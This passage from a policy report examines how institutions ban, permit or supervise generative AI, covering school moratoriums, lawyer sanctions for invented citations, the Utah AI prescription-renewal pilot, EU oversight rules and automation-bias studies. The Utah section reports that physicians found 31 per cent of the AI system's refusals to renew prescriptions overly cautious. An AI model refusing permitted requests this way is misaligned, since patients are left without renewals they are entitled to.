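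The Italian authority later fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people properly, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court did not clear OpenAI of the violations but found that Italy had no right to judge the company, PPC Land reports. The three-year case therefore left no fine in place, whereas the emergency order, whatever its legal basis, led to changes in the product within a month, probably because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back.

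### Limits set by developers

Developers set usage policies that restrict what customers may do with their models. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bars tailored legal or medical advice without the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional. It also bars automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as credit, employment and essential government services. A benefits office that uses OpenAI's models may therefore be required by contract to have a person review such decisions, even if no regulator yet requires it.

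A developer can enforce such a policy by training the model to refuse, by running software that flags suspicious requests, and by closing accounts. These methods work best when the text of a request shows that it is forbidden. The developer can't see whether a doctor read the model's answer before the patient did, so in practice it relies on the customer to meet a condition like that.

Developers sometimes cannot tell from a request whether its purpose is harmful, because a security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find an exploitable flaw in the same program. They can deal with this by giving different users different access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two products built on one model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or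 biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

In April 2026, Anthropic had initially given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This evidence supports keeping the model away from attackers, but gives weaker support for the expected benefit to defenders, who need to find flaws before they can fix them.

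It is hard to know how many attacks this arrangement has prevented. It also excludes people who have good reasons to use the model but don't belong to an approved organisation, such as an independent security researcher. It protects the public only until somebody publishes the weights of a model with similar abilities.

### Rules for pupils and staff

On 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, both restricted generative AI. Los Angeles had banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York City had blocked it a month later, but by August 2023 both districts were moving towards permissive policies (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The new rules cover far more than ChatGPT. The table compares them with the rules for state employees in Iowa.

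| | New York City schools | Los Angeles schools | Iowa state staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No student-facing generative AI up to grade 8; limited uses in high school | No generative AI for students on district devices | No free AI tools without written approval; no personal accounts for work |
| Exceptions | Assistive technology for disabled students; tools that English learners need | Teachers | Waivers |
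| Enforcement | District must approve software before schools use it | Blocking software; the district can track activity on its accounts | Each agency's leaders set their own procedures |
| Duration | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year | No end date |

New York bans younger children from using AI and allows older ones some uses. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lists what high schools may do. All their students take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and how to use it. Students on career courses can use the AI tools of their field under a teacher's supervision. Schools can also apply to join one of five pilots, in which most students would use an approved tool for 10 to 45 minutes a week. Teachers may plan lessons with AI but can't use it for grading or for decisions about students. The approval process checks a tool's privacy and security but not yet whether it helps anyone learn.

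Until this year, Los Angeles schools let students aged 13 or over use approved AI tools once they had completed lessons in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. Administrators, acting on their own authority, replaced this system with a ban. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) describes school board members learning of the change at a committee meeting. The district had no policy on what students do with their own devices. Other cities may go further. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that school board candidates in Chicago are signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

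Generative AI is hard to define in a school because Google Search puts an AI summary above its results, and design and translation programs have AI built in. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the search summaries, but they will still see them. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor quoted in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), thinks districts probably mean to turn off chatbots and tools that do a student's work. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, calls it "a lazy argument" to give up on a ban because AI is everywhere, and expects restrictions to push companies to remove the worst features. Both seem right. A district can block the main chatbots on its own laptops, and it buys enough software to influence suppliers, but it can't keep all AI-generated text away from its students.

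The State of Iowa's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) restricts both which tools employees use and what they do with the output. They must check it thoroughly, and may not use it word for word or as the sole basis for a final business decision. The ban on verbatim use seems the least useful of these rules, since an employee can comply by changing one word and still miss a wrong figure. The policy also requires that members of the public using a state chatbot can always switch to a human. Delaware is more permissive about tools. Its policy sets out when staff may use consumer products such as ChatGPT, but bars those from outside the United States, Government Technology reports.

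### Use that continues out of sight

The review *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies* (Schneider, Abraham and Meske, 2024; since updated) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which more than 44 per cent reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. It links this to how easily employees can access the tools. An employee can open a chatbot without help from the IT department, and has a strong incentive to do so if it makes the work faster.

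Given the survey's results, an employer can't treat a ban as proof that nobody uses the model, but the results don't show that bans fail. The survey counts every kind of breach, including the misuse of approved tools, and an organisation with no policy can't have any breaches. The true figure could also be higher, because people may be reluctant to admit to breaking rules.

Schools have the same difficulty. In a 2025 RAND survey, 54 per cent of American middle and high school students reported using AI for school. A Los Angeles student who can't open a chatbot on a district laptop can still open one on a phone at home. Nobody at the school will then know which tool the student used or be able to teach them to use it better.

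### What a school ban might cost

Few studies of how AI affects learning provide strong causal evidence. A Stanford review of November 2026 by Walker, Fesler and colleagues found only 52 that did in a collection of 1,686 papers, and much of that evidence came from universities. AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when they used it to produce work, though neither use helped consistently.

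Some of the studies found harm. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues of almost a thousand Turkish high school students, those who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam without it than students who never had one. A version that withheld answers and gave hints written with teachers largely avoided this. Another study in the review, using data from an American mathematics platform, found that after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, and then did worse on the pasteable problems in supervised tests.

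The average result is more encouraging. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) combines 14 other experiments and puts the mean gain at 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.19 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.)

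The best case for allowing AI comes from Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as tutors that asked questions and simulated clients for students to interview. Li and colleagues randomly assigned classes to start at once or a term later, and compared how much each group's scores on exams taken without AI had changed from earlier years. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when measured by class (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.51) and by 0.32 when measured by student. Engagement and satisfaction did not detectably change.

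The intervals are wide, and the courses were mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. The instructors also got technical support and put effort into redesigning their courses, which might have raised scores somewhat even without AI. Still, the results are good evidence that a university that banned AI from all teaching would lose some educational benefit.

Results from schools are mixed. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of an AI tutor set to coach students without giving answers. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what the same practice platform achieves without AI. The median student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, so students would have lost little if it had been banned. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of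 learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics after eight weeks in which teachers built an AI tutor into their lessons.

On this evidence, New York's rule for high schools, which allows specified uses under a teacher's supervision, looks better than a complete ban. Little of the research concerns children in the early grades, so a ban there is mainly a precaution. It is defensible for a year, especially if the district uses that time to learn more. New York plans to evaluate its pilots and expects recommendations from an advisory coalition in April 2027.

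### Choosing between a ban, a permit and open use

An institution has to choose among banning a use, permitting it under named conditions, and leaving staff free to use the model subject to ordinary review. It should make the choice separately for each use. Four questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

1. How bad is the worst error that could realistically happen? If it is minor, allow open use and check samples.
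2. Can someone undo the error before it does serious damage? If so, and if somebody would notice it in time, open use with review is usually enough.
3. If nobody can undo it, could a reviewer spot it beforehand, with the time and information that reviewer would really have? If so, permit the use on condition that the review takes place. If not, ban it.
4. Can the institution enforce the ban? If not, it should restrict something it does control and offer an approved tool for the rest.

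The last two questions interact, as some invented numbers show. Suppose staff want to use a model 1,000 times a month. Each use saves £10 of their time, but one in 200 contains an error that costs £3,000, which is an expected loss of £15 a use. If a check costs £3 and catches 70 per cent of the errors, each use with review gains

£10 − £3 − 0.3 × £15 = £2.50

or £2,500 a month in total. A ban that everyone obeys gains and loses nothing. If 40 per cent of the use continues in secret and unchecked, however, the ban loses 400 × £5 = £2,000 a month, and permitting the use with review is clearly better. But if the check catches only one error in ten, use with review loses £6,500 a month, and even the badly enforced ban is the better choice.

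The calculation assumes that secret use is as risky as open use. Secret use may be riskier, because people use worse tools, or safer, because they use the chatbot only for trivial tasks. The calculation also assumes that reviewers read what they approve. Reed and colleagues hold the institution responsible for ensuring this through training and procedures.

If a school lets students write essays with a chatbot, the worst result is that they never learn to write. That takes years to correct, and a teacher may not notice it because the essays can be excellent. The third question therefore points to a ban, but the school can't enforce one at home. It can have students do assessed writing in class without devices, which makes a chatbot much less useful for getting a grade. A chatbot tutor that gives hints during a supervised lesson is a good candidate for a permit. A teacher who drafts a quiz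 with a model can simply read it through before using it.

A wrong drug dose can kill, but a pharmacist can check a dose against a standard reference and the patient's record in a few minutes. It therefore makes sense for a hospital to let a model propose doses on condition that a pharmacist checks them, rather than ban the use. Summaries of long medical histories are harder to check, because a doctor who reads only the summary can't notice that the model has left out an allergy. The hospital should permit them only where the doctor also checks the critical facts in the record. It should ban a chatbot from counselling suicidal patients overnight with no staff watching. The hospital also needs to provide an approved tool, or some doctors will put patients' details into an unapproved one on their phones.

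Staff in a benefits office can use a model to edit letters and read them before posting. Using one to stop payments is riskier, because repaying the money later won't reverse an eviction. A caseworker with the full file and enough time could catch many wrong recommendations, but one with 60 files to close that day probably couldn't. The office should therefore ban the use of the model to decide claims or to rank claimants by suspicion, as the Dutch tax authority's scoring system did. It might permit staff to use the model to find relevant documents in a file. The ban is fairly easy to enforce because the office controls the payment system and can prevent it from stopping a payment without a caseworker's name and written reasons. A caseworker could still get those reasons from a chatbot on a phone, so a supervisor should sometimes ask the caseworker to explain a decision with the file open.

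## Checking a model's output before anyone relies on it

If a hospital lets a model propose drug doses on condition that a pharmacist checks them, it has to decide what counts as checking. Professions had to answer this question long before language models, because partners sign work that trainees drafted and doctors sign prescriptions that nurses prepared. Their regulators have mostly applied the same duties, unchanged, to work produced by models.

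### Lawyers and their assistants

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct bind lawyers once a state adopts them, as nearly every state has in some form. Rule 5.1 requires partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules. It also requires anyone who directly supervises another lawyer to make reasonable efforts to see that the lawyer follows the rules. Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for help from people who aren't lawyers. According to ACC Docket, it grew out of worries in the 1980s about paralegals and other staff.

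Under either rule, a supervisor answers for someone else's breach only if the supervisor ordered or approved the conduct, or knew of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. But a supervisor who makes no reasonable effort to supervise breaks the rule even if no error follows.

The association applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) reports that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the technology but don't have to become experts. Managers must set clear policies on its use, and supervisors must train people and see that they comply. Under the opinion, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large number of long contracts may not need to read every contract if the lawyer has already compared the tool's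 summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

Checking only a sample of a model's output is sensible where errors are common enough to show up in a small sample and a missed one does limited damage. It would be a poor way to check legal citations, because looking up a case takes minutes and a single invented one can lead to a disciplinary referral.

### Invented citations

In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two such cases together, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a junior barrister had cited five cases that did not exist in a claim against a council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research that a client had done with AI, and had filed documents with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It considered that it had grounds to start contempt proceedings against the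 barrister, but chose not to.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, and that lawyers who rely on someone else's research have the same duty. The court said that existing guidance on the misuse of AI had not been enough, so heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical and effective measures. In future cases, it will ask whether they did.

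*Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in Alabama the following month, shows how a check can fail among experienced lawyers. A large firm, Butler Snow, was defending a former head of the state's prisons. One lawyer drafted two motions, and a more senior colleague added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. Neither the first lawyer, who filed the motions, nor the head of the practice group, whose name was in the signature block, checked the additions. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send the order to their clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases.

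The judge did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and required approval before they used it for research. This matches the structure of Rule 5.1, since the firm had made reasonable efforts and the individuals had ignored them. The result would probably have been different if the firm had known that its lawyers routinely ignored the policy.

Courts in 2026 have continued to punish lawyers who sign filings without checking them. In February a federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 in *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com*. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT received the largest fine, but the judge also fined colleagues who had put their names to the filing without verifying its citations. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lighter penalty, in which a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour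 course on using AI, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. In a January ruling that AFP also quotes, Judge Linda Kevins of New York wrote that invented cases waste the time and money of the opposing side and the court, and can harm the reputations of the judges falsely named as their authors.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of these decisions. It contained 206 cases in July 2025, according to NPR (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin explains that the list generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It therefore misses false citations that nobody noticed, or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote anything. The tenfold increase in 15 months could reflect more invented citations,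 more judges looking for them, or both. The list can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in that time, but it is good evidence that publicity and fines haven't stopped the problem.

Output from specialist research software still needs checking. These tools retrieve real documents before they answer, yet they hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, according to research by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The same article mentions a 2026 state court rule that requires the signer of a filing to verify that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule is useful mainly because it specifies what the signer must check, whereas a busy lawyer under a general duty to be careful could think that a quick read was enough.

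### Brokers

American brokerages work under a more detailed rule, FINRA's Rule 3110, which puts the Exchange Act's idea of reasonable supervision into practice. It requires each firm to maintain a system of supervision "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law. The firm must write its procedures down, appoint a qualified principal (a licensed supervisor) for each type of business and assign every registered broker to a supervisor. Supervisors generally can't supervise their own work, report to someone they supervise or have their pay set by someone they supervise.

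Whether a message must be checked before it goes out depends on how many people will receive it. Under a companion rule, a principal generally has to approve material meant for more than 25 retail investors in a 30-day period before the firm uses it. For letters and emails to fewer people, the firm can review a risk-based selection afterwards. So if a broker has a model draft a newsletter for 5,000 customers, a principal must approve it first, but a drafted reply to one customer may go out unread. This is a reasonable way to ration reviewers' time as long as the replies vary. If the model makes the same mistake in 5,000 separate replies, the harm is as great as from the newsletter, and the firm may not have read any of them.

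FINRA also requires the firm's record of a review to identify the reviewer, the message, the date and what the firm did about any significant problem. Under the rule, merely opening a message isn't sufficient review. A supervisor can delegate the reading but stays responsible for it.

In Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to language models as they do to any other technology. If a firm uses a model to scan its brokers' emails for misconduct, for example, its procedures should address the model's accuracy and reliability and the integrity of the data, whether the firm built the tool or bought it. The generative AI section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, suggests, without adding new rules, that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people review outputs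 and regularly check them for errors and bias. Recording the version is perhaps the most useful of these steps, because a supplier can update a model overnight, and a firm's earlier checks may be little evidence of how the new version performs.

### Doctors and the Utah pilot

Medicine restricts who may sign a prescription. State and federal law doesn't technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, as Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes. A doctor who drafts one with a model therefore has to adopt it as their own. Utah has waived its rules for an experiment, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

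The experiment began with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The patient proves his or her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system compares the prescription with pharmacy records, asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, reduces the amount of review in steps:

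- In phase one, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it.
- In phase two, renewals go straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review all of them afterwards for the next 1,000 patients.
- In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The list of permitted drugs had about 190 entries, so 250 patients with one renewal each would have provided an average of 1.3 cases per drug. The system could have left phase one before a physician had checked how it handled some of the drugs. Utah has since fixed much of this. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 renewals within that group and only with the office's approval. If there were ten groups, physicians would read at least 2,500 renewals in advance.

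The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. That answers the board's worry about phase one, but it is no reason to think that the later phases will be safe. The state will need the evidence from phase one to judge that.

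Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. Where the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 31 per cent of the system's refusals overly cautious.

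The 97 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks because a second physician examined only the cases in which the first had hesitated. This second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the approved cases to a second physician. The state's slides for the board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that physicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That comparison is more meaningful, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

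The Doctronic agreement names the measures of success but sets no pass marks. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, a later agreement with another company, Legion Health, does set them. Physicians must agree with the system in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases, which allows at most four disagreements, and in more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's first-reviewer rate of 91 per cent would mean about 22 disagreements in 250. The comparison is rough, because a request for more information is a mild disagreement. In an update about three months into the pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gave Doctronic's own ratings of the disagreements, none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office.

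A physician can also agree with an AI's recommendation because both lack the same fact. The reviewers judged the information that the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected, but don't reliably contain recent laboratory results or a hospital's note that the patient should stop taking a drug. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full medical records or speak to a clinician. It reasoned in part that ordinary renewals aren't much better, since a covering doctor often approves a queue of requests with little individual review.

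That comparison is fair to Doctronic, but it sets a low standard. According to the memorandum itself, a patient's history matters most in long-term conditions. Its proposals for the riskier drugs are better, because they specify what the reviewer must have. For blood thinners such as apixaban, the system would have to ask about signs of bleeding and planned surgery before every refill, and pass any "yes" to a physician. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician's visit around day 90.

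It is harder to establish who is responsible for a refill. The state says in its published answers that a licensed physician's name will be on every refill, so that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order". But under the signed agreement, the licensing division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, provided that he or she relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. From phase two, a physician's name can therefore be on a refill he or she hasn't read, with little risk of discipline from the division. Patients can still sue, and the company answers to the state for the pilot as a whole. The waiver may even be fair, since the physician can't answer for a decision the state allowed a machine to make. In that case, though, patients can learn little from the name about who checked the refill.

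### High-risk systems and published text in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human review between the developer and the deployer. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite other evidence that should lead them to reject it.

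Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that buys a model to assess loan applicants could therefore break the law if its loan officers need a manager's permission to override the model, even if the developer supplied a working override button. If the bank has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

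After this year's delay, both articles apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. They cover only high-risk uses. The act's list includes AI that helps a court research and interpret the law, but not a tool that helps lawyers write briefs for that court.

McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to meet the requirement or who the responsible person is. Companies often give the job to whoever they already have, including former employees who return as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune also cites a report that several of the hundreds of contractors who grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do it. A deployer can require competence and authority in a job description and still give the reviewer so much work that using a second model looks like the only way to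 finish.

Since 2 August 2026, under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI generated it. Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect* (Mackay, 2026) says the review must be "substantive". The act doesn't use that word, but a regulator could reasonably read it in, since otherwise an editor could avoid the label by reading only the headline.

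The exemption gives publishers a reason to say they reviewed a text, and outsiders can't easily check whether they did. Mackay notes that text from some of Anthropic's models now carries an invisible watermark, but the watermark shows only that a model was involved. It can't distinguish an article that an editor rewrote from one that an editor merely approved. A newspaper that relies on the exemption would be wise to keep the edited drafts and the editor's name, even where the act doesn't expressly require them.

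### What the rules have in common

Each set of rules requires a responsible person to check the model's output before anyone relies on it, and most address what that person needs.

| | American lawyers | American brokers | Utah refills | EU high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Whoever signs the filing | A designated principal | A licensed physician | People the deployer assigns |
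| Competence | Reasonable understanding of the tool | Qualified by experience or training | Utah medical licence | Competence and training |
| Authority to reject | Can refuse to sign | Can refuse approval when the rules require it in advance | Can block a refill in phase one | Can disregard, reverse or stop |
| Time to check | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | "Support", undefined |
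| Record | Signature; some courts require more | Reviewer, message, date, action taken | Decision logs, monthly agreement rates | System logs for at least six months |

None of them specifies how long a check should take. Some flexibility is necessary, since a two-line email and a 40-page brief need different amounts of time. But employers are most likely to cut checking time, because the main reason to use a model is to save time. A duty to make reasonable efforts must include allowing enough time for them. A regulator could enforce this without setting a fixed time by asking the deployer to estimate how long a proper check takes, then comparing the estimate with the reviewer's workload. For example, if each file needs half an hour, a caseworker who approved 60 in a day can't have checked them all properly.

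An EU deployer's logs show what the system did, but the rule on logs doesn't require a record of what the human reviewer looked at. FINRA's rule does require one, which makes it the best model for anyone drafting a general requirement, though a dishonest reviewer can still fill in the form without reading the message. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question, how many errors an honest reviewer catches.

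### One brief, checked two ways

Suppose a law firm uses Heron, the invented model from earlier, to draft a brief with 24 citations. The firm must file it by five o'clock on Friday. The draft has four faults. One case doesn't exist. Another is real but is cited for the opposite of what the court decided. A quotation from a third is missing the word "not". The draft also leaves out a recent appeal ruling that goes against the client.

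In the first version, a partner receives the draft at a quarter past four on Friday. She reads it for half an hour, improves the opening and finds the argument persuasive. She doesn't recognise the invented case, but its name looks ordinary and there are 23 others she might not recognise either. She signs, and the firm's system records "reviewed by partner, 4.45 p.m." The draft goes to court with all four faults. The partner is competent, has full authority to reject the draft and leaves a record, so on paper the firm has most of what the rules require. But she spends her time on the prose, where none of the faults is visible.

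In the second version, an associate gets the draft on Thursday morning, along with access to a database of published judgments. He opens each case at the cited page and compares it with the sentence in the brief that relies on it. At six minutes a case, this takes nearly two and a half hours. He discovers the invented case as soon as he searches for it. He finds the other two errors only because he reads the pages, so software that only checked that each case exists would have missed them.

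Checking the citations can't reveal the appeal ruling, since the brief doesn't mention it. The associate has to search separately for cases against the client, which takes another hour. He should do this without Heron, which has already missed the ruling once. He then gives the partner a list of the cases, noting for each the page he read, whether it supports the brief, and what he changed. She opens a few of the cases herself and questions him about one before signing.

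On Friday afternoon, the partner thinks of another argument and adds two citations. The associate has to check those as well, even though they came from his boss. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the invented cases entered at this stage. The associate can insist on the check more easily if the firm has a rule that nobody files a brief until someone other than the person who added a citation has read the case. If the associate can't finish by five, the partner should take out the new citations or ask the court for more time.

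At $250 an hour, the associate's 3.4 hours cost $850. A firm that compared this only with a $1,000 fine, and thought the court probably wouldn't notice, would skip the check. Hand's formula leads to a different result because it counts everyone's losses. The client may lose the motion, and the opposing lawyers and the judge may spend hours looking for a case that doesn't exist.

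## Measuring what reviewers catch and setting how much they check

A partner signs the brief in both versions of the law firm's check, but only the associate who opens the cases finds the faults. The two checks differ in their detection rate, the share of a model's errors that a reviewer catches among the outputs reviewed. The professional rules don't require anyone to measure this rate, and Utah's agreement rates measure something else. But without it, an institution can't tell how much protection its reviewers provide or how many outputs they should check.

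### Green's case against relying on review

Laws that require human review are based on the assumption that people can do it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, bills and official documents and compares that assumption with the evidence. Some of these policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others let the machine advise as long as an official has the discretion to overrule it. The seven strictest call for the official's involvement to be "meaningful".

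An agency can evade a rule against purely automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Discretion helps only if officials override the algorithm at the right moments, and Green cites evidence that they often don't. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants who would have been released based on their scores. Under policies on meaningful oversight, reviewers are expected to understand the algorithm and weigh its advice against everything else they know. Yet studies have found that explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

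Requiring review that doesn't work may do harm. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm on the grounds that an official will catch its mistakes, then blame the official for missing one. Green proposes requiring the agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval before using it.

Most of Green's evidence concerns algorithms that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Reviewers can't look up the answer to that question the way a lawyer can look up a case cited by a language model. Green also cites an exception, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence therefore doesn't show that people can't check a language model's output, but it does justify asking anyone who relies on such checks to measure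 how well they work.

### People who receive wrong answers

Researchers can measure detection by planting errors in a model's output and seeing who notices. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

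About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice that gap.

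The trial shows that 20 hours of training and complete freedom to ignore ChatGPT's advice were not enough to protect these doctors from bad advice. It doesn't show that they would have done better without ChatGPT, because both groups had access to it, or that training is useless, because everyone had been trained. The trial also differs from ordinary practice, since a hospital would be unlikely to keep a model that was wrong half the time.

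Shaw and Nave found a larger effect with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In their first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles, some with a chatbot set to give right or wrong answers at random. People without the chatbot solved 46 per cent. Those who had it solved 71 per cent when its answer was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. Participants who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it about four times in five. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 12 points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

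These participants had little at stake and no professional knowledge to draw on. Shaw describes the work in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* as a clean demonstration of the effect, not a complete account of how people use AI.

Professional experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. These percentages don't carry over to language models, because the product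 was imaginary and supposedly read images. But people who review a language model's output have often also seen a long run of good answers before a bad one.

### Code and court files

Programmers have probably checked more model output than any other profession. In a survey of 116 developers, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that only a quarter read every line of generated code before running it, and that 99 per cent had at some time accepted code that later revealed a subtle bug. One such bug is enough to count towards the 99 per cent, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds. A more informative finding is that developers who read carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53), although people who think of themselves as careful may also be slower to admit mistakes.

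Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code may not help much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked software engineers' eyes during code review and found that the engineers looked longer at code labelled as a model's work but reviewed it no more thoroughly. A manager who measured only the time spent could have mistaken this for better review.

The most detailed figures on legal review come from Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. In California, fewer than 9 per cent of defendants in debt collection cases respond, so someone at the court has to check that the debt collector's papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students to do this check and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.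 Some students, chosen at random, also had a language model's assessment of whether each requirement was met, with links to the passages it relied on.

| Defect in the papers | Number in sample | Caught without the model | Caught with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, or claim too old | 35 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 75% | 67% |
| Request goes beyond the original claim | 19 | 58% | 95% |
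| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 17 | 82% | 76% |
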